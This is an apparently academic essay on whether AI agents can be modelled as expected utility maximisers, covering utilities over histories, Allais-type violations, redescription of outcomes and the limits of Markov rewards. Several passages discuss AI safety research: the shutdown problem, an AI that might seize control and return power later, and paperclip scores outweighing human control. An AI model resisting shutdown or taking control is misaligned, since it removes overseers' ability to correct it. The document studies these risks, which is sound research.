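An agent can maximise expected utility and still follow rules against particular actions if its utility function is defined over actions. A post from May 2026 makes this point in reply to a common argument in AI safety, according to which utility maximisers have no such rules, care about the future without limit and always want more resources. Suppose one trading program maximises only profit. A second program gets a utility of 1 for copying the first whenever the first would trade legally, 1 for making no trade whenever the first would break the law, and 0 for anything else. The second program maximises expected utility while following a rule against illegal trades, and it gives up only the profits from those trades.

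Utilities over histories can account for promises. Suppose someone promises on Monday to help a friend move house on Saturday, and on Thursday is invited to a party that Saturday. Helping is worth 3 to them and the party 6, but breaking a promise subtracts 5. Going to the party then scores 1, so they help the friend. If they had promised nothing, they would have gone to the party. The choice on Saturday depends on what happened on Monday, but the utility function doesn't change.

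The model also allows goals with an upper limit. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it has made, up to a maximum of 100, gains nothing from making a 101st. A limited goal doesn't guarantee limited effort, though. An agent that cares only about whether a particular house stays safe would always prefer a higher chance of safety, and might seek a lot of power to get it. An agent that also cares about the resources it uses can have a reason to stop. Suppose its utility is 1 if the house stays safe and 0 if not, minus 0.01 for each guard. It won't add a second guard to raise the chance of safety from 99% to 99.5%, because the expected gain of 0.005 is less than 0.01.

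An agent's options may also be limited. A chess program chooses among legal moves, so it never compares them with hacking into its opponent's computer. It can play far better than any human without having preferences about anything outside the game.

### Habits and choice without calculation

A 2022 online discussion about why researchers focus on expected utility maximisers began with several doubts. One was that AI systems trained with rewards may acquire values that apply only in certain contexts, and so have no single fixed ranking of their options.

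People's choices vary with context in a similar way. Schwarz's list of alleged counterexamples includes one from the economist Amartya Sen, about a polite guest who prefers the second-largest slice of cake. Offered slices of size 3, 2 and 1, the guest takes the 2. If only the 2 and the 1 are left, the guest takes the 1, which seems to reverse the earlier preference. But both choices maximise utility if the guest's utility is the size of the slice, minus 5 for taking the largest one available. The three slices then score −2, 2 and 1, and when only the 2 and the 1 are left, they score −3 and 1.

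Context can also change what an agent believes. The model needs no special utility function to explain why a walker takes an umbrella only on grey mornings, because a grey sky makes rain more likely.

However, the context has to affect either the outcomes or the agent's beliefs about them. Suppose a patient accepts an operation when a doctor says that 90% of patients survive it, but refuses when the doctor says that 10% die. Both statements describe the same lottery over living and dying. If those are the only outcomes, the lottery has one expected utility, which can't be both higher and lower than that of avoiding the operation.

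On the as-if reading, even a device that calculates nothing can fit the model. One example is a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5, if we assign a large penalty to time spent outside that range and a small penalty to each use of the switch. If the room responds at once, the thermostat follows the best possible policy in the long run, because switching earlier would only mean switching more often.

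The AI researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues that insisting utilities be stored inside the agent is like refusing to count sheep with natural numbers because, according to physics, sheep are made of something more complicated. This is a good defence of the as-if reading, although checking a count of sheep is much easier than checking that one has found the right utilities.

### Cycles and missing preferences

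Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which no numbers can satisfy. These preferences involve no risk, so changing the agent's probabilities or its attitude to gambling can't make them fit the model.

Some preferences without a cycle can't be represented either, for a similar reason. Someone who can't taste a single grain of sugar may be indifferent between any two cups of coffee that differ by one grain, yet prefer a cup with no sugar to a cup with a thousand grains. Indifference means equal utility, so each cup must have the same utility as the cup with one more grain. The unsweetened cup must then have the same utility as the cup with a thousand grains, which contradicts the preference for the unsweetened one.

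The model also requires the agent to be able to compare any two options. This is hard to check directly, because an agent with no preference between A and B may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. We can distinguish these cases by improving A slightly. Suppose someone is choosing between a job as a teacher and a job as a carpenter, and prefers neither. If they are indifferent, the two jobs have equal utility, so adding £100 a year to the teaching salary should make them prefer teaching. If they still prefer neither job, but would rather teach with the extra £100 than without it, no utility function fits their preferences. Carpentry would need the same utility as teaching at both salaries, but teaching must have more utility at the higher salary.

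*The shutdown problem* proposes using missing preferences of this kind to make AI agents safer, by training agents to have no preference between two trajectories (courses of events) in which shutdown comes after different lengths of time. Suppose such an agent collects coins. It prefers six coins to five if shutdown comes after an hour in both cases. But it has no preference between five coins with shutdown after one hour and five coins with shutdown after two hours, and it still has none if we add a coin to the first option. The preference for more coins makes the agent useful, and the missing preferences are meant to remove its reason to resist shutdown. The agent fails the improvement test, so expected utility cannot represent its preferences over these trajectories.

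An agent without a preference still has to do something. If the coin collector always took the two-hour option, an observer who saw only its choices would conclude that it preferred that option. If it picked each option about half the time, and adding a coin to one made no difference, the observer could tell that it lacked a preference, because a maximiser that was indifferent before the coin was added would always take the improved option afterwards.

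### The Allais pattern

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known conflict with independence in 1953. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version in which someone draws a ball from an urn with 80 red balls, 19 green balls and 1 blue ball. You choose between A and B, and separately between C and D.

| | Red (0.80) | Green (0.19) | Blue (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
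| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people choose B and C. In the first choice they will probably get nothing either way, so they try for the larger prize. In the second, they could have £1,000 for certain, and they don't think a chance of £200 more is worth a 1% risk of getting nothing.

Let u(0), u(1,000) and u(1,200) be the utilities of the three sums. If B is better than A, then

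0.80 u(0) + 0.19 u(1,200) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.80 u(0) + 0.20 u(1,000)

and subtracting 0.80 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.19 u(1,200) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.20 u(1,000).

If C is better than D, then

u(1,000) > 0.80 u(1,000) + 0.19 u(1,200) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.80 u(1,000) from both sides leaves

0.20 u(1,000) > 0.19 u(1,200) + 0.01 u(0).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the utilities are. The two choices differ only in what a red ball pays, which is £0 in the first and £1,000 in the second. Within each choice, both options pay the same if a red ball is drawn, so by independence the red balls shouldn't affect the decision.

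An expected utility maximiser can't prefer both B to A and C to D, whatever its utility function for money. Diminishing marginal utility can make someone cautious, but in both choices. With square-root utility, B has a higher expected utility than A (about 6.6 against 6.3), and D has a higher one than C (about 31.9 against 31.6). A more cautious agent, for whom £0 is worth 0, £1,000 is worth 1 and £1,200 is worth 1.02, prefers A to B and C to D.

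Schwarz thinks it is coherent to want a predictable result. He would include in the outcomes of D the fact that the agent has passed up a sure thing, which makes the pattern consistent with the model. But if the outcomes are sums of money, as economists often assume, the model is false of anyone who shows the pattern.

### A fair coin toss

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also discusses an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat, which she can give to her daughter Abbie or her son Ben. She slightly prefers to give it to Ben, but she would most like to toss a coin for it, because that is fairer.

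Suppose a mother would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it directly to either Abbie or Ben. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", she can't be maximising expected utility. If the first outcome is worth 9 and the second 10, the coin toss is worth 9.5, so she should give the treat to Ben. Other numbers don't help, because the average of two numbers can't be higher than both. An expected utility maximiser therefore never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes.

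This restriction also excludes a gambler who likes suspense for its own sake, if the outcomes include only the winnings. It doesn't exclude a footballer who takes penalties in unpredictable directions. A goalkeeper who could predict the kicks would save more of them, so being unpredictable raises the footballer's chance of scoring.

Academian gives a similar example in *VNM expected utility theory*, in which a parent has one car to give to a son or a daughter, and suggests a looser reading of the theory, where "indifferent" means only that the parent won't give up anything important to get one option instead of another. A mild preference for deciding by coin toss is then acceptable. But suppose the toss came with a 2% chance that neither child got the car. If a car for either child is worth 1 and no car is worth 0, the toss is worth 0.98. A parent who still chose it would violate independence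 even on the looser reading. We can measure the conflict by how much risk of losing the car the parent would accept for the sake of fairness.

One could instead count "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss" as a separate and better outcome, which removes the violation. This is a natural description of what the mother wants, but Academian and Schwarz both note that it undermines the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care where the randomness comes from.

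### Absolute priority and refusals of risk

Some people think that certain values matter infinitely more than others. Academian's example is someone who prefers green socks to red ones, but wouldn't give up the slightest chance of immortality to get them. This person violates continuity, which requires some probability p at which green socks for certain are exactly as good as a lottery that gives immortality with probability p and red socks otherwise. No such p exists, because the person prefers the green socks if p is 0 and the lottery if p is above 0.

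An ordinary utility function can come close to giving immortality absolute priority over sock colour. If immortality is worth a million units of utility and green socks are worth 0.001 units more than red ones, the person would give up at most about a one-in-a-billion chance of immortality to get green socks instead of red. Under absolute priority they would give up no chance at all, but this difference would be very hard to detect by observing which socks they choose.

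Some statements that sound like absolute priority are compatible with continuity. Academian quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would prefer an 80% chance of living forever, plus a tiny chance of an extremely long life, to an 80.0001% chance of any finite lifespan. Academian thinks this could mean that Yudkowsky puts immortality on a separate, higher scale. But the preference also fits a single utility function on which living forever is worth 1 and no finite life is worth more than 0.99. The chance of living forever is then worth at least 0.8, and the chance of a finite lifespan at most about 0.792.

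Melvin Hausner showed in 1952 that if we drop continuity but keep the other axioms, an agent can have several utility functions, ranked by priority. In the simplest case it has two, one for important matters and one for trivial ones. It compares options by the expected value of the first and uses the second only to break exact ties. Academian argues that this hardly differs from the usual theory in practice, because exact ties are rare. That seems right, but the rarity of ties also makes absolute priority a strange description of real people. Almost any choice, even one between two shops selling socks, could slightly change the chance of a fatal accident, so someone who gave survival absolute priority would almost never get to choose socks by colour.

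Continuity also explains why the model can allow a rule against an act but not a refusal to accept any risk of a harm. Suppose a walker has a rule against taking other people's umbrellas, so any history in which she takes one loses 1,000 units of utility, and her utilities otherwise lie between 0 and 10. If she knows that an umbrella belongs to someone else, she leaves it, whatever the weather. The rule is absolute in these cases because she knows whether she would be breaking it.

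Now suppose she finds an umbrella that is probably hers, on a day with a 30% chance of rain. As before, carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to her and going without has an expected utility of 7. If she is 99.95% sure the umbrella is hers, the expected penalty is 0.5, so taking it has an expected utility of 7.5 and she takes it. If she is only 99% sure, the expected penalty is 10 and she leaves it. A walker who refused any risk of taking someone else's umbrella would violate continuity. She would rather take an umbrella that is certainly hers than go without, but would rather go without if there were any chance of a mistake, so no probability of a mistake would make the two options equally good.

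The same problem arises for an agent that refuses any added risk of causing a death, however small the risk or large the benefit. A very large penalty can approximate this refusal. If a death has a utility of minus a billion and no benefit has a utility above 10, the agent rejects every risk above about one in a hundred million, which is strict enough for most decisions. The agent could also treat "knowingly adding to the risk" as a forbidden act in itself, which turns the refusal into a rule about actions.

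Suppose the walker could prevent herself from stealing five umbrellas tomorrow by stealing one today. If her utility function subtracts 1,000 for each theft, she maximises utility by stealing one today, but many people with a rule against stealing would still refuse. We can represent their stricter rule, for example by making every utility ten times smaller for each day of delay, so that one theft today is worse than five tomorrow. But then the walker would hardly care about anything that happens next week. We can usually write a utility function for a rule, but it may also give the agent preferences we didn't intend.

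### One simple goal about the future

Many misunderstandings about AI systems come from a narrow picture of a maximiser as an agent with one simple goal about the future state of the world, such as having as many paperclips as possible. Under that definition, a system that follows rules, keeps promises, or finishes a task and stops can't be an expected utility maximiser.

The 2022 question concluded that the AI systems that matter probably won't be expected utility maximisers, and that talking about the dangers of maximisers was at best a distraction. One reason it gave was that preferences can depend on context or on the path an agent has taken, but a utility function over histories can include both. Another was that some agents rank only some of their options, and this does conflict with the model, as the improvement test shows.

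One participant in that discussion pointed out that the narrow picture is odd when taken literally. The universe will probably end in much the same way whatever an AI system does, so an agent that cared only about the final state would have almost no reason to prefer one action to another. Requests such as "don't kill anyone" are about what happens before then.

The May 2026 post accepts that some utility functions over actions are trivial, such as one that rewards a robot for twitching. It therefore treats the dispute as a practical one about which utility functions people will find easy to train and want to use. Goals about the state of the world have an advantage because feedback on them can arrive sooner. For example, a trading firm learns its profits every day, but courts take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The post suggests that training a trader to follow the rules would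 at most roughly double the cost, since one could train a ruthless trader first and then train a second system to imitate it except when it breaks the rules. That estimate is only a guess, but the post is right to treat the question as practical, because the axioms don't favour goals about future states over any others.

Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), uses an example from Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* to show that whether choices are wasteful depends on which outcomes we assume the agent cares about. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for mushroom, and a third to get back to onion. If the customer cares about which pizza they end up with, they have wasted three cents. But they might not care about pizza and instead enjoy making the waiter run back and forth,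 in which case they have spent three cents on entertainment.

Byrnes applies the same distinction to AI systems that let people switch them off. He imagines a system that scores each plan on whether it will lead to lots of paperclips and on whether humans will remain in control throughout, and then combines the scores. The second score has to cover the whole course of the plan, because a system that only wanted humans to be in control *eventually* might take over now and hand back power much later. A utility function over histories can distinguish that plan from one in which humans never lose control. But if the system adds the two scores and the first has no upper limit, enough paperclips will outweigh the loss of human control. The designer would also have to cap the value of paperclips or combine the scores differently.

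One reply is that many writers on AI risk did have the narrow picture in mind, so pointing out that the model allows other utility functions doesn't answer their argument. *There are no coherence theorems* collects several statements that any agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser wastes resources or behaves self-destructively. Such statements are hard to apply without some assumption about what the agent wants. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a June 2025 post, Byrnes argues that Yudkowsky and some others seem to expect very capable AI systems to care only about future states, "at least as a strong default". He thinks this picture lies behind Yudkowsky's argument that superhuman AI will behave like a utility maximiser. Yudkowsky's essay relies on humans being able to notice a machine defeating its own purposes, and Byrnes objects that nobody could notice this if the machine might want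 any history at all.

The counter-reply is that some of these writers meant utilities over whole trajectories. A commenter on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* pointed out that earlier technical papers on shutdown did not limit utility to future states. One, which Byrnes admitted he hadn't read, gave rewards for histories. Another, the 2015 paper on corrigibility that Yudkowsky co-wrote, assigned utilities to complete histories, which in its simple example consist of an action, an observation and a second action. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky also accepts that someone may value the feeling of certainty while making a decision, but he thinks this would be a strange thing to care about when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake.

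So the papers refute the claim that this research considered only goals about future states, but they don't refute Byrnes's point about the essay, whose examples assume that the customer cares about pizza and the hospital administrator cares about lives. Those assumptions are reasonable for people but need separate support for an AI system.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* argues that an AI system with a rule against killing anyone itself would not necessarily build a successor with the same rule, whereas one that wanted more people to be alive would want its successor to share that goal. Goals about the world might therefore survive as AI systems build new ones, while rules about their own actions disappear. Byrnes replies that someone who builds a robot to murder a friend is still a bad friend, so a rule can cover what an agent's creations do. He agrees that powerful AI systems will probably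 have some goals about the distant future, but thinks they could also have other preferences, as people do.

Another of his critics argues that one can't just say a system could care about human control, but has to write down the utility function to see whether it works. This demand is reasonable but may be hard to meet. Bushnaq notes that a utility function over entire histories can become enormously long, and says it is then probably better to look for another model of the system's behaviour. The trading program's rule fit in one sentence only because that sentence relied on the reader to know what counts as a legal trade.

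## Can any behaviour be represented this way?

A utility function over histories can represent an agent that keeps a promise, refuses illegal trades or likes making waiters run about. The same method produces such a function for every deterministic policy, which is one that gives exactly one action after each history. Almost any behaviour therefore fits the model if we can describe outcomes however we like, but much less fits once those descriptions are restricted.

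### A recipe that fits every policy

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, explains the recipe, which he had seen in earlier work. For every history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it doesn't.

The utility of a complete history is the sum of these numbers over all its steps.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Suppose it runs for ten steps and could twitch, walk or stay still at each one. The recipe assigns 1 to each twitch and 0 to any other action, so the robot gets the maximum utility of 10 by always twitching. The recipe also works for an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", or one that looks up its actions in a table filled in at random. If the robot never stops, its total is infinite, but we can instead assign 0 to each twitch and −1 to any other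 action. Twitching for ever then scores 0, and any other behaviour scores less.

We need to know the whole policy before we can write this function down. Consider an agent that makes one of two observations and then takes one of two actions, ten times over. It might have to act after any of 699,050 different histories, so its policy is a list of 699,050 choices. The utility function is the same list with a 1 beside each choice. It is no shorter than the policy, and we can't use it to predict a choice that isn't already on the list.

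Shah concludes that we can't infer that an agent has goals just because we can model it as an expected utility maximiser, even if we also know it is intelligent. A twitching robot might contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about robot builders and doesn't follow from any theorem. He also expects that an agent with an explicit utility function inside it would usually pursue goals, because an agent can only store a fairly simple function.

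### Chance outside the agent and inside it

Shah presents the recipe for a world without chance, in which a policy leads to exactly one history, but it also works when the environment is random. The walker carries an umbrella when the forecast is 10%, leaves it at 20% and carries it again at 30%, so no utilities for the three outcomes fit her preferences. But the forecast is part of her history, so the recipe can give 1 for carrying the umbrella after a forecast of 10% or 30% and for leaving it after a forecast of 20%. She then scores 7 in a week, whatever the weather. If one morning in five has a 20% forecast, a walker who carried the umbrella on those mornings too would average 5.6 a week.

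The recipe even covers the Allais pattern, in which people choose B over A but C over D. The agent observes what it is offered, so an offer of A or B leads to a different history from an offer of C or D. We can assign utility 1 to taking B after the first offer and to taking C after the second. This doesn't contradict the proof that no utilities fit the pattern, because that proof assumed the outcomes were sums of money.

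An agent's preferences between lotteries over histories can still violate the axioms. But its policy shows only which option it takes each time, and it never faces the same history twice, so its choices can't conflict with each other.

An agent that randomises is harder to represent. Suppose someone plays rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who doesn't adapt, and picks each move with probability one third. If the three moves have equal utility, this mixture maximises expected utility, but so does playing rock every time. If rock has a higher utility than the others, playing it every time is better than mixing. As with the mother's coin toss, the mixture can't be better than every option in it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use this game to illustrate that the rewards normally used to train AI systems can't make random play the only best policy.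 The same argument applies to utilities over histories.

The model can therefore represent the player only as indifferent. It assigns the same utilities to a player who picks rock half the time and one who picks it a tenth of the time, so it leaves out the only difference between them. We could get around this by imagining that the player rolls a mental die and treating the result as an observation. "Rock after 1 or 2, paper after 3 or 4, scissors after 5 or 6" is a deterministic policy, so the recipe applies to it. But then we have moved part of the agent into its environment, and we would have to see the die to predict the player's move.

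### Trading in a circle

An agent can also appear to have circular preferences and still fit the model. Imagine one that starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, pays another to swap the banana for a carrot, and pays a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It seems to prefer bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots. But suppose each penny is worth 0.01 units of utility and the agent's tastes change over time, so that the item it holds at each moment has the following utility.

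| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrot | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Making all three trades scores 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, while keeping the apple throughout scores 1. Stopping after one or two trades also scores less than 2.97, so paying three pence to complete the circle is the agent's best option.

No record of trades could refute an explanation of this kind. Two choices that seem to conflict always happen at different times, so if outcomes have dates, the choices involve different outcomes. But then we can learn nothing about Wednesday's choices from Tuesday's. Some tastes do depend on the time. For example, many people want coffee in the morning and wine in the evening, and we can check this by watching them for a few more days. In the fruit example, however, our only evidence that the agent's tastes changed is the trades we wanted to explain.

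### Splitting an outcome in two

Dating the fruit is an example of redescription, which means describing outcomes in finer detail so that an apparent violation of an axiom disappears. Philosophers mostly discuss milder examples, where the extra detail is something a person might well care about.

Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes the Allais pattern with larger prizes. Maurice prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. He also prefers $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. As with the urn, no utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million fit both preferences.

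Now suppose that "nothing, after giving up a sure million" is a separate outcome with a utility of −5, while plain nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 1.5. In the choice between the two long shots, the chance of $5 million has an expected utility of 0.15 and the chance of $1 million has 0.11. In the other choice, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.99, and the sure million has 1. Maurice's choices now maximise expected utility. But with these utilities for money, the sure million is better only if the disappointing outcome is worth less than −4, which makes it more than four times as bad as winning a million is good.

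In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz defends this way of handling the example and cites the philosophers Paul Weirich and James Dreier, who had noted that describing outcomes in more detail removes such violations. He argues mainly that people care about politeness, safety, fairness and predictability as well as money, so a description that mentions only money is not a neutral starting point that others are "redescribing". He notes that philosophers often explain violations away like this, while people in other fields rarely do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors define an outcome as he does, to include every fact that matters to the agent.

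Schwarz thinks that the dispute between philosophers and economists about redescription is largely verbal. Economists want to derive regularities such as the law of demand, so they need a utility function over goods that stays the same however people acquire them. Philosophers want a general account of how goals and information lead to action. Schwarz accepts that the philosophers' model fits any behaviour and makes no predictions on its own. He thinks it should fit any behaviour, because for any behaviour we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to display it.

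He is right that the two groups often talk past each other, but they can still disagree about a matter of fact, such as whether Maurice dreads ending up with nothing after giving up a sure million. The split describes him well only if he feels that dread.

In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object that redescriptions like this one are usually incomplete. Suppose the result depends on a ball drawn from an urn, and the gamble pays $5 million on balls 1 to 10. If Maurice takes the sure million and someone then draws ball 7, he has missed a much larger prize, and he could regret that too. If this regret lowers his utility by more than 0.1, the sure million is worth less than 0.99 and he should take the gamble. The redescription works only if he would hardly mind missing $5 million but would be devastated to lose a sure million.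 That may be true of some people, but it is a much more specific claim than "Maurice would feel regret".

Baccelli and Mongin also complain that the redescription saves the axiom trivially. Once the gamble has an outcome of its own, independence no longer connects Maurice's two choices, so the axiom neither forbids the pattern nor predicts it. When they tried to develop the idea with existing formal theories of regret and disappointment, they could keep the axiom or reproduce the Allais pattern, but not both. They quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa on the drawback of this flexibility, which is that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

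### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescription. His rule is to treat two versions of an outcome as different outcomes if and only if the difference between them could justify preferring one to the other.

Amartya Sen describes someone who accepts an invitation to tea when the alternative is to stay away, but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Most people would think it reasonable to care whether the host keeps cocaine, so Broome's rule lets us treat tea with and without cocaine on offer as different outcomes. The rule doesn't let us make a similar distinction for the patient who accepts an operation that 90% of patients survive but refuses one in which 10% die. The wording gives the patient no reason to prefer one operation to the other, so these choices still violate expected utility theory. For Maurice, whether we can distinguish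 the outcomes depends on whether it is rational to mind giving up a sure thing.

Schwarz objects that people can have preferences that aren't rational. Suppose someone always pays extra for a banknote with an even serial number, though both notes buy the same things. Under Broome's rule the two notes must have the same utility, so this person fails to maximise expected utility whenever they pay extra. Schwarz would say that they do maximise it, but have an odd desire. His answer is better for describing real agents, because a model that leaves out the serial numbers will mispredict this person's choices.

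Broome's rule can also be too permissive. Dreier pointed out that we can often find a reason that would justify someone's choices but isn't their reason. Politeness would justify a guest's taking the second-largest slice of cake, for example, but the guest may have misjudged the sizes. Baccelli and Mongin discuss an alternative, based on Dreier's work, that treats two outcomes as different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. They think it is the best of the proposed rules, and it suits a descriptive model well.

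The rule is hard to apply, though. We could ask Sen's guest whether the cocaine mattered. But Maurice might not understand if we asked whether he distinguishes two kinds of nothing, and if he said he feared regret, that wouldn't settle which outcomes to split. And if we infer the preference only from the choices that puzzled us, the rule excludes no behaviour.

### Attitudes to a gamble as a whole

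Buchak argues that some reasonable people care about a gamble as a whole, and that splitting its outcomes misdescribes these people. She compares two people who would both take $50 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, so her choice depends on what the sums are worth to her. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something, so he bases his choice on the worst result the gamble might bring.

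Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with a worse outcome x and a better outcome y, which has probability p, its value is

u(x) + r(p) × [u(y) − u(x)]

where the function r reflects how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better than the worst result. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If Bob values every dollar equally and r(p) = p², the coin toss is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 to him, so he would take $26 instead.

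The same r produces the Allais pattern without assuming any disappointment. If $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2, the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, while the 11% chance of $1 million scores about 0.012. The gamble with a 1% chance of nothing scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × (2 − 1), or about 0.990, which is less than the sure million's score of 1.

We can still describe Bob as an expected utility maximiser if we let the utility of a prize depend on the gamble it came from. The easiest way is to give every outcome of a gamble the value he puts on the whole gamble. "Winning $100 in this coin toss" and "winning nothing in this coin toss" are then both worth 25, so the gamble's expected utility is 25. But it would still be 25 if Bob thought he had a 90% chance of winning, so the description fits any beliefs. Buchak argues in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that if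 redescriptions split outcomes very finely, too many utilities and probabilities fit the agent's preferences, and if they don't, no consistent utilities fit.

*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (Pettigrew, 2014) proposed a redescription meant to avoid this dilemma. It calculates the utility of a prize in a gamble from the prize's ordinary utility, its probability and its position among the other prizes. Buchak works through examples with an agent called Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². One gamble has prizes worth 3, 5 and 6 to Rhoda, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

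| | Worst prize | Middle prize | Best prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Weight under Buchak's rule | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary utility | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| New utility | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary utility, minus 5 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| New utility after the subtraction | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The weights come from r. For example, Rhoda has a 0.7 chance of getting more than the worst prize, so the worst prize has a weight of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Each prize's new utility is its ordinary utility multiplied by its weight and divided by its probability. The risk-weighted value of the gamble is 3 × 0.51 + 5 × 0.33 + 6 × 0.16 = 4.14, and its ordinary expected utility using the new utilities is also 4.14.

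Buchak had doubted that consistent utilities could be found, but she accepts that Pettigrew has found them. She now objects that they don't describe anything recognisable. In the table, the best prize has the lowest new utility. The zero point of ordinary utility is arbitrary, so subtracting 5 from every ordinary utility changes none of Rhoda's preferences, but it moves the best prize from the bottom of the new ranking to the top. We therefore can't tell from the new utilities which prize Rhoda would rather have.

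Pettigrew's method shows that we can represent Rhoda as maximising expected utility, and Schwarz would still rather keep the familiar formula and restrict the utilities in this way. But Buchak describes Bob better. Pettigrew's utilities combine what Bob wants with how he feels about risk, while Buchak keeps these separate from each other and from his beliefs, so we can measure each one and use it to predict other choices.

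### Lotteries that nobody could offer

Describing outcomes in more detail also makes the representation theorems harder to apply. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require the agent to have preferences between all lotteries over the outcomes. If an outcome includes facts about how the agent got it, many of these lotteries are impossible.

Schwarz mentions the distinction between a sure $1,000 and $1,000 won in a gamble. If these are separate outcomes, the theorem requires preferences about a lottery with a 50% chance of "a sure $1,000" and a 50% chance of nothing. Nobody could offer this lottery, because a person with an even chance of getting nothing isn't sure of $1,000. The mother with one treat also couldn't choose a lottery that is certain to lead to "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss", because Ben would win a fair toss half the time.

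These impossible lotteries matter because we would need them to measure the utilities. Suppose we want to check that "nothing, after giving up a sure million" is worth −5 to Maurice. If it is, he should be indifferent between plain nothing and a gamble with a five-sixths chance of $1 million and a one-sixth chance of the disappointing outcome. But Maurice can give up a sure million only if someone offers him one, and then taking plain nothing would also mean giving it up, so he can never face the choice that would test the number.

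Whole histories cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) assumes preferences over all probability distributions over histories, and notes that the environment limits which of these an agent can bring about. The twitching robot never has to choose between a history with nine twitches and one with eight. Shah's recipe gives these histories utilities of 9 and 8, but we could give both 0, or swap the two values, as long as ten twitches scored the most. All of these functions fit the robot's behaviour, so we can't use that behaviour to determine a utility function up to scale and zero point, as the theorem would let us do if we knew all the robot's preferences.

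One reply is that the missing preferences are hypothetical, which is easier to accept for an ideally rational agent than for a twitching robot. Schwarz suggests another reply, which is to use Jeffrey's theory. In that theory, agents have preferences between propositions, so it can describe outcomes in detail without requiring impossible lotteries, but it determines the agent's beliefs less precisely.

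### Utilities that depend only on the present

The recipe stops working if utility can depend only on the states of the world, meaning what a series of snapshots would show. If a twitch leaves everything where it was, twitching and staying still lead to the same states and so have the same utility. No utility function over states can therefore make the robot's policy better than doing nothing.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, usually allows a little more. The reward at each step can depend on the current state and action, but not on anything earlier. Researchers call this a Markov reward. The agent tries to maximise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that maximising an expected total of rewards covers everything we mean by goals and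 purposes.

A Markov reward can pick out any single deterministic policy that responds only to the current state. Skalse and Abate give 0 to the policy's action in each state and −1 to every other action, which is Shah's recipe with "state" in place of "history". But a Markov reward can't pick out a policy that depends on the past, such as that of an agent in a room that never changes, which presses a left button and a right button in turn. If one button has the higher reward, pressing it every time is better than alternating. If the rewards are equal, every sequence of presses is equally good. A utility function over histories can rank alternation highest by giving 1 to each press that differs from the one before.

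Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*) asked whether a Markov reward can make a chosen set of policies better than all others. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but it doesn't matter which. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes these four better than every other policy.

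A smaller example, similar to another of theirs, makes the reason clearer. An agent visits two rooms in turn, whichever buttons it presses, and presses button 1 or button 2 in each. It should press different buttons in the two rooms. Let the rewards for buttons 1 and 2 be x₁ and x₂ in one room and y₁ and y₂ in the other.

| | Buttons pressed | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1, then 2 | x₁ + y₂ |
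| Acceptable | 2, then 1 | x₂ + y₁ |
| Unacceptable | 1, then 1 | x₁ + y₁ |
| Unacceptable | 2, then 2 | x₂ + y₂ |

The totals of the two acceptable policies add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do the totals of the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Similarly, on the grid, if moving left and moving up are both best in every square, then moving left in one square and up in the next must be just as good.

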